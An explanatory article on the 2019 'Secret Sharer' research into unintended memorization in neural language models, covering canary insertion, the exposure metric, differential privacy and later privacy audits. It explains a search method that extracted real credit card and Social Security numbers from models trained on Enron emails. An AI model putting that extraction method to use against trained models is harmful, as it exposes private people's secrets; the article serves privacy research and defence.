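# "The Secret Sharer": the 2019 BAIR Blog post on unintended memorization in neural networks

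## What did the 2019 post show about secrets in training data?

"Evaluating and Testing Unintended Memorization in Neural Networks" is an August 2019 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) lab's blog, with Nicholas Carlini as the only listed author. It concerns the privacy risk that a neural network trained on private text, such as emails or messages, may retain details that someone with access to the network could extract. Robohub, a robotics news site, republished the post with permission on 14 August.

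The results come from a longer paper, *The Secret Sharer*, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in Santa Clara that same month. Carlini, Liu, Úlfar Erlingsson, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song worked at Google Brain, the University of California, Berkeley, and the National University of Singapore. The first preprint, from February 2018 (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), has the same main title and many of the same experiments, along with a few that the final version omits.

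The post's central finding was that a small network trained on news text containing one random nine-digit number assigned that number a higher probability than any other nine-digit number.

### What a language model predicts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which may be a word or, as in this experiment, a single character. Multiplying the probabilities of successive characters gives the probability of a whole sequence. These products are tiny, so researchers usually work with log-perplexity, the negative base-2 logarithm of the sequence's probability:

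log-perplexity(x₁…xₙ) = −log₂ Pr(x₁…xₙ) = Σ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

Log-perplexity is lower when a model gives a sequence a higher probability. If a model predicts digits no better than chance, it gives each one a probability of 1/10, and nine digits have a log-perplexity of about 30. If it gave the correct digit a probability of 1/2 every time, the log-perplexity would be 9.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. A language model's loss is essentially its log-perplexity averaged over characters. Training loss is the average over the text the model learns from, and test loss is the average over text the researchers hold back. One pass through the training text is an epoch. Both losses fall over the early epochs, but if training goes on too long, test loss levels off and then rises while training loss keeps falling.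 Training past that point is overtraining (the post uses the broader word "overfitting").

### One number in five megabytes of news

A secret here means a rare piece of training text, such as a card number, that does not help the model with its task. To study secrets under controlled conditions, Carlini and colleagues inserted an artificial one, called a canary, into the training data to see whether the model would memorize it. A canary is a phrase with a randomly chosen part. In the post, they added "the random number is 281265017" once to the Penn Treebank, a standard research collection of about 5 MB of news text. The model was a two-layer LSTM with about 600,000 parameters. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it.

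Given the prefix "the random number is 2812", the trained model correctly supplies the remaining digits, 65017. Without those first four digits, it does not produce the number. Yet the inserted number has the lowest log-perplexity of all one billion possible nine-digit endings.

These two results are compatible because they test different things. In free completion, a digit has to be more likely than every other character, and in news text the word "is" seldom precedes a nine-digit number. Carlini and colleagues illustrated this in their conference slides with a similar canary, a made-up Social Security number. One slide completes the sentence "Nicholas's Social Security Number is" with "disappointed in an", a later one with "20th in the state", and the last with the inserted number. The ranking compares numbers only with other numbers. It also scores each number as a whole, which matters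 because the canary's opening digits need not be the most likely ones. In the preprint, a search that built up numbers digit by digit and kept the 10,000 best partial candidates rarely found the canary for this reason.

The alternatives in the ranking have to be as random as the canary. A model of English will give "Mary had a little lamb" a far higher likelihood than the four random words "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase occurred in its training text. The difference would reflect ordinary English usage rather than memorization. The slides instead compare "correct horse battery staple" with "agony library older dolphin", an equally odd phrase. Random digits are an even cleaner control because nothing about English favours 281265017 over 281265018, so a strong preference for the first must come from the training data. The post calls it unintended memorization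 when a model gives a particular secret a much higher likelihood than chance would explain.

In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues checked whether the result could have been a fluke of a single run. They trained 100 models for one epoch each and compared the inserted number with one other random number. The inserted number had the lower log-perplexity in 88 cases, where chance would give about 50. When they repeated the full training several times, the inserted number ranked first in 80% of runs and in the top ten in the rest.

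The headline finding that a model can memorize a secret from a single appearance is sound, but the same preprint shows that a model does not necessarily memorize every such secret. With ten canaries in the data, each appearing once, only 11% were uniquely extractable, and with a hundred the share fell to 1%, so the model tended to store about one of them, whichever it happened to be. When each canary appeared five times, all of them were extractable in sets of up to 100, and 98% in a set of 500.

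The model also had not simply stored a copy of all its training data. At 32 bits each, its parameters take up 2.4 MB, and the Penn Treebank compresses to 1.7 MB, so the model could conceivably have held a full copy. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues rounded every parameter to one of 256 values, which shrinks the model to about 0.6 MB. Its loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19, and the canary still ranked first. It is less clear why such a small model would store a useless number. In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues conjecture that training forces the model to compress ordinary text by finding patterns in it, but random digits have no pattern, so the model can predict them better only by storing them.

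### Memorization without overtraining

Two further runs test whether this memorization comes from overtraining, in which case stopping training earlier would prevent it. Both use exposure, a score that rises by one each time the canary's rank improves by a factor of two. A canary the model has never seen typically scores around 1, and one that ranks first among a billion scores about 30.

In the first run, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on 10% of the Penn Treebank and tracked exposure throughout the first three epochs. Exposure jumped whenever the model trained on the batch that contained the canary, and fluctuated or fell slightly in between. After one epoch it was 3, which places the canary in roughly the top eighth of candidates. After three epochs it was 8, or the top 1/256.

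The second run used only 5% of the data so that the model would overtrain quickly. Test loss reached its minimum at epoch 10 and then rose. Exposure climbed steeply until epoch 10 and then stopped rising, and by epoch 40 it was somewhat lower. Carlini and colleagues concluded that memorization goes along with learning, since exposure increases only while the model is learning.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported. The canary was already at or near the top of the ranking when test loss was lowest, so stopping training then would not have protected it. The evidence is much weaker for the second part, that further training adds nothing. The canary ranked first at every epoch after the tenth, so its rank could not improve and only its estimated score could still have risen. The experiment also used only one small model, trained on a twentieth of a small dataset.

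Newer work on fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on specialised data, supports the first part and contradicts the second. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on student essays, clinical cases and synthetic job applications, all containing personal details. Memorization was usually present by the epoch with the lowest loss on held-back text, but it kept rising until roughly ten times that many epochs had passed, then levelled off. Stopping early prevented much of the memorization, but not all of it.

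They also found a mechanism that fits the 2019 canary well. In one experiment, 1% of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the application, so the model could only memorize it. The model memorized these numbers far more strongly when it trained on the full mixture than when it trained on the same few examples alone. Those examples alone gave it nothing general to learn, and its loss on held-back data was lowest after one epoch. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept that loss improving for several more epochs, each of which was another pass over the favourite numbers. A loss averaged over a whole collection barely reflects any one number inside it, so a model can have a healthy test loss and still have memorized a secret.

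Evidence from larger models agrees with the post that memorization can start early in training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked passages that the finished Pythia models, a family of open research models, can recite word for word. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on these passages separated from the loss on comparable, unmemorized passages within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of the total. By step 10,000, the model was predicting over 80% of their tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, at about the time its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off. But the researchers chose natural English passages that the finished model had memorized, so the results are weaker evidence about a random number that appears once in the training data.

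### Architecture and batch size

Carlini and colleagues next tested whether the effect was specific to the LSTM. They trained nine networks, each with about 620,000 parameters, on the same task. The recurrent networks reached an exposure of 35 to 38. (Values above 30 are possible because the researchers estimated exposure from a fitted curve instead of counting.) The convolutional networks, which look at a fixed window of text at a time, reached 18 to 24. Among a billion candidates, those lower scores still correspond to a rank between about 60th and 4,000th. The convolutional networks were also worse at predicting text, with test losses of 1.24 to 1.29, compared with 1.16 to 1.18 for the recurrent networks, so their lower exposure could be due to their design, to having learned less, or both.

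Batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each parameter update, made a larger difference. The researchers trained ten models at each setting and averaged the exposure. Models of the same size ended with nearly the same test loss, so this comparison is fairer than the one between architectures.

| Batch size | Exposure, 50 units per layer | Exposure, 100 units | Exposure, 200 units |
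|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 32 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 18.9 |
| 128 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| 256 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 28.8 |
| 512 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 26.0 |
| 1024 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 27.0 |

Carlini and colleagues summarise this as larger batches producing more memorization. Exposure rises with each increase in batch size for the two smaller models, but for the 200-unit model it peaks at a batch size of 128 and then drops somewhat. Two models that predict text equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much they have memorized. Using small batches to limit memorization slows training and makes it harder to spread over many processors. When the researchers compared models of equal accuracy, the choice among six optimizers, the rules for turning errors into parameter updates, made no significant difference to memorization.

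The batch-size effect has reappeared at a much larger scale. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters reproduced more training text verbatim as the batch grew from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens, while the total amount of training text stayed the same. The increase was largest for passages that appeared more than 32 times in training.

### Small models, many passes, random digits

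The Penn Treebank results come from networks that were tiny even by 2019 standards, trained on a few megabytes of text. The canary appeared once in the data, but the model trained on it again in every epoch, which can add up to dozens of times. Developers of large language models use far more text and typically train on most of it only a few times.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, controlling the number of copies from one to 256. With the same number of copies, the models memorized the insertions less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. The 2019 canary was never absent from training for that long, because it appeared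 again in every epoch.

The test is also limited by its use of random digits, which keep the statistics clean but may be unusually easy to memorize. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) repeated the same random string in every batch and found that models consistently memorized the more random strings more easily than the more predictable ones. A canary test could therefore overstate the risk to a secret with more structure, such as a password made from a name and a year.

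The effect also occurs with real secrets, not just planted numbers. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. They tried to extract ten real credit card and Social Security numbers that the emails contained, and recovered three. Each of these models had also been trained on only a few megabytes of text.

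## How is exposure calculated, and what does a score mean?

Exposure measures how much a model would help someone guess a secret. The calculation starts from the randomness space, R, the set of all values a canary could have taken. For a nine-digit number, R contains a billion values. The model assigns each value a log-perplexity, which is lower for more likely values. The canary's rank is its position when the values are sorted from most to least likely, so a rank of 1 means that the canary is more likely under the model than any other value.

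### From guesses to a score

Imagine an attacker who wants the number and can check each guess. Without the model, the attacker can only try values at random and will need about |R|/2 guesses on average. With the model, the attacker can try the likeliest values first and will reach the canary after exactly as many guesses as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

(|R| / 2) / rank

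Carlini and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of this factor, which is log₂|R| − log₂ rank − 1, and drop the final 1 for simplicity. That leaves the definition:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂ rank

For a nine-digit number, log₂|R| is 29.9, and the scores work out as follows.

| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Reduction in guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 500 million times fewer |
| 2 | 28.9 | 250 million times fewer |
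| 1,000 | 19.9 | 500,000 times fewer |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 500 times fewer |
| 500 million | 1.0 | none |
| 1 billion | 0 | twice as many |

Because of the dropped 1, a model that gives the attacker no help produces a median score of 1, not 0, for a number it never trained on. The average is higher, at about 1.44 according to Jagielski (2023) in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, because a canary can by chance score far above 1 but cannot score below 0. Jagielski therefore prefers to report the median.

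The highest possible score depends on the size of R. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because revealing one secret out of a vast number does more damage than revealing one out of a few dozen. But it makes scores from different tests hard to compare. In their fine-tuning study, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rank each real personal detail against at most 63 others of the same type, so their maximum is 6. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, the maximum is 13.29, the value for 10,000 candidates. A secret with a score of 6 ranks first among 64 candidates, but about 16 millionth among a billion. The share of candidates at least as likely as the secret is 1/64 in both cases, but the attacker's first guess succeeds only in the smaller set.

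### Estimating the rank

Computing an exact rank requires scoring every value in R. In the 2018 preprint, Carlini and colleagues did this for a nine-digit number in about four hours. They estimate that a 16-digit card number would take up to 4,100 years on a single graphics processor, so they offer two ways to approximate exposure.

Both use a rearranged version of the formula. Rank divided by |R| is the share of all values that are at least as likely as the canary, so exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. A random sample of alternatives gives an estimate of the share. If 125 out of 1,000 sampled numbers are at least as likely as the canary, the share is about 1/8 and the exposure is about 3.

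Sampling works poorly for highly exposed canaries, which matter most. When none of the 1,000 sampled numbers is as likely as the canary, the sample shows only that the share of numbers that likely is probably small, and cannot distinguish an exposure of 12 from one of 29. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each canary with 256 newly generated ones, so counting alone cannot establish a score much above 8.

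The second approximation fits a smooth curve to the log-perplexities of the sampled alternatives. Carlini and colleagues use a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Writing the fitted curve as ρ(x), they take the area under it to the left of the canary's log-perplexity as the share of values at least as likely:

exposure ≈ −log₂ ∫ ρ(x) dx, from 0 to the canary's log-perplexity

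This is extrapolation, because the canary may be much likelier than every alternative in the sample. The estimate can therefore exceed the true maximum. In a real list of a billion numbers, the share that are at least as likely as the canary can't fall below one in a billion, because the canary is on the list, but the area under a smooth tail has no such minimum. The networks that scored 35 to 38 on a nine-digit canary had estimates of this kind. Carlini and colleagues point out that the estimate has the advantage of distinguishing a canary that is only slightly likelier than every alternative from one that is much likelier.

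The estimate's reliability depends on how well the curve fits the extreme tail. A standard statistical test on a million samples found no significant mismatch between the curve and the data, but this is weak evidence about the tail. Any exposure above 20 depends on the likeliest millionth of candidates, and a million samples contain on average only one of those. In a more direct check, reported in the preprint, Carlini and colleagues compared estimated scores with the actual number of candidates as likely as the canary. Canaries with an estimate of 30 or more ranked first most of the time. The estimate is therefore good enough to tell whether a canary is near the top of the list, but the difference between 35 and 38 does not correspond to any difference in rank.

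### Reading a score as a p-value

If a canary's value is chosen at random and the model never trained on it, the canary is equally likely to land at any rank. Its chance of landing in the top half is 1/2, in the top quarter 1/4, and so on, so the probability of an exposure of k or more by luck is about 2⁻ᵏ. A reader can therefore treat exposure like a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The Penn Treebank canary scored 8 after three epochs, and a score of 8 or more would happen by luck about one time in 256.

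*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) applies the same logic to testing whether a developer trained a model on someone's text. The paper argues that most such tests are unsound because nobody can calculate their false positive rate, which is how often they would wrongly indicate that the developer used the text. Attaching a randomly chosen identifier to a news article avoids this problem. The article's owner can rank that identifier among all those that could have been chosen, and can calculate the false positive rate from the random choice alone.

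Each exposure score covers one canary. Among 64 canaries that a model never trained on, the highest score will typically be about 6 by luck, and a quarter will score 2 or more. Jagielski recommends comparing any summary of several canaries with what random guessing would produce. In the same note, Jagielski relates the median score to membership inference, or guessing whether a known example was in the training data. Suppose the median exposure is 10, and an attacker labels any string with a lower loss than the median canary as "trained on". The attacker will correctly label half the canaries and wrongly label about one in 1,000 unseen strings.

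Interpreting exposure as a p-value also requires alternatives that were as likely as the canary before training. Random digits meet this condition, but many kinds of private data do not. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next. A sequence of randomly chosen places is so implausible that a real journey will outrank it whether or not the model memorized that journey. Kouam and colleagues instead compared each person's journey with journeys by people with similar habits. The resulting scores showed no correlation with ordinary exposure.

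### Rank is not likelihood

An exposure of 10 means that about one alternative in 1,000 is at least as likely as the canary. The formula uses likelihoods only to rank the candidates, so the score does not mean that the canary is 1,000 times as likely as an alternative, although the original publications can be read that way. In the post, Carlini describes exposure in terms of the ratio of the canary's likelihood to that of sequences left out of the training data. The conference slides by Carlini and colleagues show the canary's probability divided by the expected probability of another candidate. The paper describes a canary with an exposure of 10 as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, and Adrian Colyer's 2019 summary repeats the figure.

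The Penn Treebank experiment shows how log-perplexity differs from exposure. Each unit of log-perplexity is a factor of two in probability. The canary's log-perplexity of 14.63 is 3.93 lower than the runner-up's 18.56, so the canary is about 15 times as likely (2^3.93). Their exposures differ by only one point. The table gives the exposure each number would have had if it had been the canary.

| Rank | Number | Log-perplexity | Exposure | How many times likelier the canary is |
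|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281265017 (the canary) | 14.63 | 29.9 | – |
| 2 | 281265117 | 18.56 | 28.9 | 15 |
| 3 | 281265011 | 19.01 | 28.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 286265117 | 20.65 | 27.9 | 65 |
| 20 | 286265177 | 22.78 | 25.6 | 280 |

Exposure depends on a number's rank, not on how much likelier it is than the others. The first-place number is about 280 times as likely as the twentieth, but their exposures differ by 4.3 points, which reflects only the factor of 20 between their ranks. A tiny lead in likelihood can also produce a high exposure. If a model gave one number a probability 1% higher than every other number, that number would rank first, with an exposure of 29.9.

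The next most likely numbers are also similar to the canary, and most differ from it by only one or two digits. Memorizing a number evidently raises the probability of similar numbers too.

### Searching for the secret

A highly ranked secret is at risk only if an attacker can find it without scoring the whole list. To find the top of the list, Carlini and colleagues use a search modelled on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. They arrange all possible secrets as a tree. The root is the known opening text, each branch adds a character, and each complete secret is the end of a path. The length of a branch is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to that character. The total length of a path is therefore the log-perplexity of the secret at its end, and the shortest path leads to the most likely secret.

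A two-digit secret illustrates the search. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 1/2 as the first digit (log-perplexity 1), 2 a probability of 1/4 (log-perplexity 2), and the other eight digits 1/32 each (log-perplexity 5). After a 7, all ten digits are equally likely (3.3 each). After a 2, the digit 8 has a probability of 1/2 (1) and the other nine share the rest equally (4.2 each). The search keeps a list of unfinished and finished strings and always takes the one with the lowest total log-perplexity next.

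| Step | String it takes | Cheapest strings on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the opening text | 7 (cost 1), 2 (cost 2), eight other digits (5 each) |
| 2 | 7 | 2 (cost 2), 70 to 79 (4.3 each), eight other digits (5 each) |
| 3 | 2 | 28 (cost 3), 70 to 79 (4.3 each), eight other digits (5 each) |
| 4 | 28 | 28 is complete, so the search stops |

The search can stop there because adding a digit never makes a string more likely, and every other string on the list is already less likely than 28. It has found the most likely of 100 numbers by extending three strings. A program that always chose the most likely next digit would have started with 7 and missed 28.

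In the worst case, where all secrets are equally likely, the search has to extend every partial string. The search gets faster as the probability the model assigns to the secret rises relative to the alternatives. For the nine-digit canary, Carlini and colleagues report that the search took about 100,000 queries to the model, while scoring every number would take a billion. Another passage in the paper gives 10,000 queries for canaries with an exposure above 30. In the preprint, they also tried sampling random completions from the model, which took about ten million attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the number.

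"The Secret Sharer" also speeds up the search by extending many strings at once on a graphics processor, which cuts the running time by a factor of 50 to 500. With this change, the first complete secret the program finds may not be the most likely, so it runs for the same number of steps again and returns the most likely secret it has found.

To test whether exposure predicts extraction, Carlini and colleagues trained models on the Penn Treebank with a random two-word phrase inserted different numbers of times. The search always recovered the phrase when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. This is a good check on the curve-fitting, but it is not independent evidence about leakage, because exposure and the search use the same log-perplexities. The threshold is also specific to that set of about 2³⁰ possible phrases. For a canary of eight words from a vocabulary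 of 267,735, extraction requires an exposure of about 144, and Carlini and colleagues describe a score of 60 on random words as too low.

### Real secrets in the Enron emails

For the Enron test, Carlini and colleagues removed attachments and quoted replies from the emails. They then trained a separate character-level model for each of six people who had sent at least one credit card or Social Security number, stopping when loss on held-back text was lowest. The search recovered three secrets, each in under an hour.

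| Sender | Secret | Times in the emails | Exposure | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | card number | 2 | 52 | yes |
| B | Social Security number | 2 | 13 | no |
| C | Social Security number | 1 | 16 | no |
| C | Social Security number | 1 | 10 | no |
| C | Social Security number | 1 | 22 | no |
| D | Social Security number | 3 | 32 | yes |
| F | Social Security number | 1 | 13 | no |
| G | card number | 1 | 36 | no |
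| G | card number | 1 | 29 | no |
| G | card number | 1 | 48 | yes |

The two extracted card numbers have scores of 52 and 48, which are lower than expected. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers, so a card number that ranks first should score at least 53.1. Taken literally, the scores imply ranks of about 2 and 36, and the search should have returned some other number. Carlini and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have used a smaller set of candidates. The last digit of a card number is a checksum, which leaves at most 10¹⁵ valid numbers and a maximum of 49.8, but that would explain only the 52. Error in the fitted curve is a likelier cause. The curve has to extrapolate to one part in 10¹⁶, and an error of a few points that far into the tail would not be surprising. The score of 32 for sender D's Social Security number is above the nine-digit maximum of 29.9, which can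 happen when scores are estimated from a fitted curve.

The seven other secrets were not necessarily safe. A Social Security number with an exposure of 22 has a rank of about 240, so an attacker who could check guesses would find it within a few hundred tries. The lowest score was 10, and a random number would score that high by luck only about one time in 1,000. Real card and Social Security numbers are not fully random, because their opening digits follow issuing rules. If a model had learned those rules, such numbers could score somewhat above 1 without being memorized. That seems unlikely to explain scores this high in a model trained on a few megabytes of one person's email.

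The attack depends on two large assumptions. The first is that the attacker can obtain the probability of each possible next character after any chosen text. A product that displays only its top suggestion doesn't provide these probabilities. The second is that the attacker knows the secret's format and the words around it. Carlini and colleagues met both conditions because they had trained the Enron models themselves.

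### Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues ran their largest test on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was an LSTM that predicted whole words. It had millions of parameters and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, and it was trained on text from millions of users' emails. They inserted canaries of five or seven random words, each between one and 10,000 times, and trained the full model on more than a billion word sequences. They treated the first two and last two words of each canary as known context, which left one or three words to guess.

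Canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences showed no sign of memorization. At 10,000 insertions, exposure reached 10, which Carlini and colleagues concluded was far too low for their search to find the canary. They attribute the low scores to the amount of training data, since the model was trained on each canary far less often than a small model is over many epochs.

The protection a score of 10 represents depends on how many possible values the canary has. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, three unknown words have eight trillion possible values, and about eight billion of them would be at least as likely as the canary. With one unknown word, only about 20 would be, and an attacker who could check guesses would soon find it. For Smart Compose, the researchers also turned the measurement into regression tests, which developers rerun to catch problems introduced by changes to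 the system.

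## Does differential privacy stop memorization, and can a canary test show it?

Differential privacy was the only defence in the 2019 experiments that kept the model from memorizing the canary. Carlini and colleagues first tried three standard ways to reduce overtraining: weight decay, which penalises complexity in the model; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and quantization, which rounds the parameters. Quantization left the canary ranked first. They tested weight decay and dropout on the full Penn Treebank and on the 5% sample that makes the model overtrain. On the sample, weight decay improved the loss on held-back text but had no effect on exposure. They trained ten models at each dropout rate and found no statistically significant reduction in memorization.

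Developers can also filter secrets out of the data before training, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, but a filter catches only the formats its designer thought of, and a typing error can make it miss a number. The researchers also tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on separate parts of the data and deleting any sentence on which the models' log-perplexities disagreed. This missed some secrets, and it also fails when a secret appears in both parts, because both models may then have memorized it.

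### A limit on what one example can change

Differential privacy does not require anyone to identify the secrets, because it limits the influence of every training example. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come from the random choices in training. Suppose D contains a secret and D′ is the same data without it. The probability of any outcome, such as a model that ranks the secret first, is at most e^ε times as high when training on D as on D′, plus a tiny δ.

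Differential privacy also limits exposure. A model that never trained on a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first. With an epsilon of 5.26 and a δ of one in a billion, training on the number can raise that chance to at most about 193 in a billion, because e^ε is about 192. At an epsilon of 89, the formula gives a limit far above 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability. The guarantee also weakens if a secret appears in several examples. With k examples, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε).

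Carlini and colleagues used DP-SGD, which changes how a model learns from each batch. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on that example, and then averages the gradients. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit C, and then adds random noise to the sum:

clipped g = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

noisy sum = Σ clipped g + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC

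With C set to 10, as in the 2019 experiment, a gradient of length 40 shrinks to 10 and a gradient of length 5 stays the same. Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and the noise masks the example's remaining effect. More noise relative to C gives a lower epsilon.

### The 2019 results

The researchers trained each private model for 100 epochs on the Penn Treebank with one canary inserted. The table shows the models that used RMSProp, an optimizer that worked much better here than plain gradient descent.

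| Epsilon | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No protection | 1.17 | 31.0 |

The search extracted the canary only from the unprotected model. None of the private scores is clear evidence of memorization, since a canary that wasn't in the training data will score 3.2 or more about one time in nine. Stronger privacy made the models worse at predicting text, and test loss was 44% higher at the lowest epsilon than without protection.

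Poor learning alone does not explain the low exposure. An unprotected model trained with plain gradient descent had a test loss of 1.86, worse than any model in the table, yet its canary had an exposure of 9.5.

Surprisingly, exposure was only 2.8 even with an epsilon of one billion. At that value, e^ε has more than 400 million digits, so the proof guarantees nothing. Carlini and colleagues concluded that even a little clipping and noise greatly reduces memorization.

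In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) compared clipping alone with clipping plus noise. They inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each, then gave the model the text before each value and checked whether it produced the value. Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B produced at least half of the values that appeared ten times. With clipping alone, Llama reached that level at 50 appearances and Gemma 2 at 20. Gemma 3 1B reached it at 50 with or without clipping. With clipping and noise at an epsilon of 5, no model produced any of the values, even those that appeared 50 times.

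Clipping alone is therefore an unreliable defence. DP-SGD's success with values that appear in 50 examples also exceeds what the proof guarantees, because the effective epsilon for such values is 250, which permits complete memorization.

### Upper and lower bounds

The 2019 post treats the mathematical proof as an upper bound on leakage and the canary test as a lower bound, since a model leaks at least as much as an attack extracts. When the bounds are far apart, as at an epsilon of one billion, the proof may be too pessimistic, the test may be too weak, or both. Carlini and colleagues note that better proofs have cut epsilon by orders of magnitude without any change to the training. On the testing side, a poor attack gives a low score even when the model is unsafe.

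A privacy audit makes the two bounds comparable by turning the result of an attack into an epsilon. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, inserts a random half into the training data, and tries to tell from the finished model which ones went in. This is membership inference. The true positive rate is the share of inserted canaries that the auditor correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of left-out canaries that the auditor wrongly labels as inserted. If S is the set of models that would lead the auditor to answer "inserted", the definition of differential privacy becomes

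true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

and rearranging it gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) showed that the result of a canary test depends heavily on the choice of canaries. Earlier audits typically used random tokens. Panda and colleagues instead ended each canary with a token that appeared nowhere else in training, because a model has a separate set of parameters for each token, and training barely changes those for tokens absent from the data. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B without privacy protection, they detected 49.6% of the new canaries, compared with 4.2% of the random ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

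If we ignore δ and sampling error, the formula gives lower bounds on epsilon of 3.9 and 1.4 for these rates. Both bounds are valid but loose, because training without noise has no finite epsilon. The new design was also not always better. On Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers detected 44.2% of the random canaries and only 28.2% of the new ones.

Panda and colleagues also audited versions of GPT-2 trained with a theoretical epsilon of 4, using a stricter calculation that allows for sampling error and needs only one training run. At 99% confidence, the new-token canaries gave lower bounds on epsilon between 0.54 and 1.01 across four set-ups, while random canaries gave zero in all four. The audit would have returned only 2.99 even if all 100 of the auditor's guesses had been correct, so the gap between these results and 4 does not show that the theoretical bound is loose. The models had trained on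 each canary about 100 times. When the researchers cut this to about one pass and kept the theoretical epsilon at 4, the audit returned zero.

An audit can also expose a mistake by finding a lower bound above the theoretical epsilon. Some figures in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* need this kind of check. The paper reports how often an attack on a fine-tuned Pythia model scores a random training example above a random unseen one. At an epsilon of 8, the average was 78% for text similar to the model's original training data and 73% for other text, and the researchers conclude that similar text is at greater risk.

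At an epsilon of 0.1, the averages were still 64% and 61%. Swapping a training example for an unseen one counts as two changes to the data, so the odds of a correct choice can be at most e^0.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. The excess over 55% must come from chance, some other difference between the two groups of text, or a fault in the private training. Any of these could also have affected the comparison at an epsilon of 8.

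### Choosing a canary

A model must be able to learn a canary, so random canaries may not be the worst case, although they seem like a natural one. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. They compared random tokens with fake office emails that another version of Gemma had written at various temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, which makes the text stranger.

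Strange but not fully random emails were easiest to detect, and canaries made of random tokens were harder to detect when each appeared fewer than 30 times. The best kind of canary also depended on how much the model could learn. In tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the ideal temperature rose with the number of added parameters. When the researchers trained the whole model, they could detect random canaries almost perfectly after ten appearances. The 2019 experiments also trained every parameter, so random digits were probably a reasonable choice for them.

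Mitchell and colleagues then tested the 2019 finding about tiny amounts of noise. They trained Gemma 3 1B on data containing each canary once, using DP-SGD with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. The noise greatly reduced memorization, as in 2019. But some of the synthetic emails still crossed their threshold for concern, a 75% detection rate at a 25% false positive rate, while every older type of canary stayed below it. Someone who audited this model with random tokens would have wrongly concluded that the noise was sufficient. The low exposure at an epsilon of one billion is therefore weak evidence of safety, although detecting that a canary was in the data is easier than extracting it.

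The wording around a secret can matter even more than the secret itself. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Avi Schwarzschild, Om Thakkar and three other OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code that the model had to give in its answer. They trained one model on customer messages that included the code and another on messages with the code blacked out, then tested both with the code hidden.

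When the code was visible during training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances, about what chance would give. That model had learned to copy the code from the message, and when the researchers put in a different code, it repeated the new one every time. The model trained with the code hidden had nothing to copy, so it could reduce its loss only by linking the code to the customer, and exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

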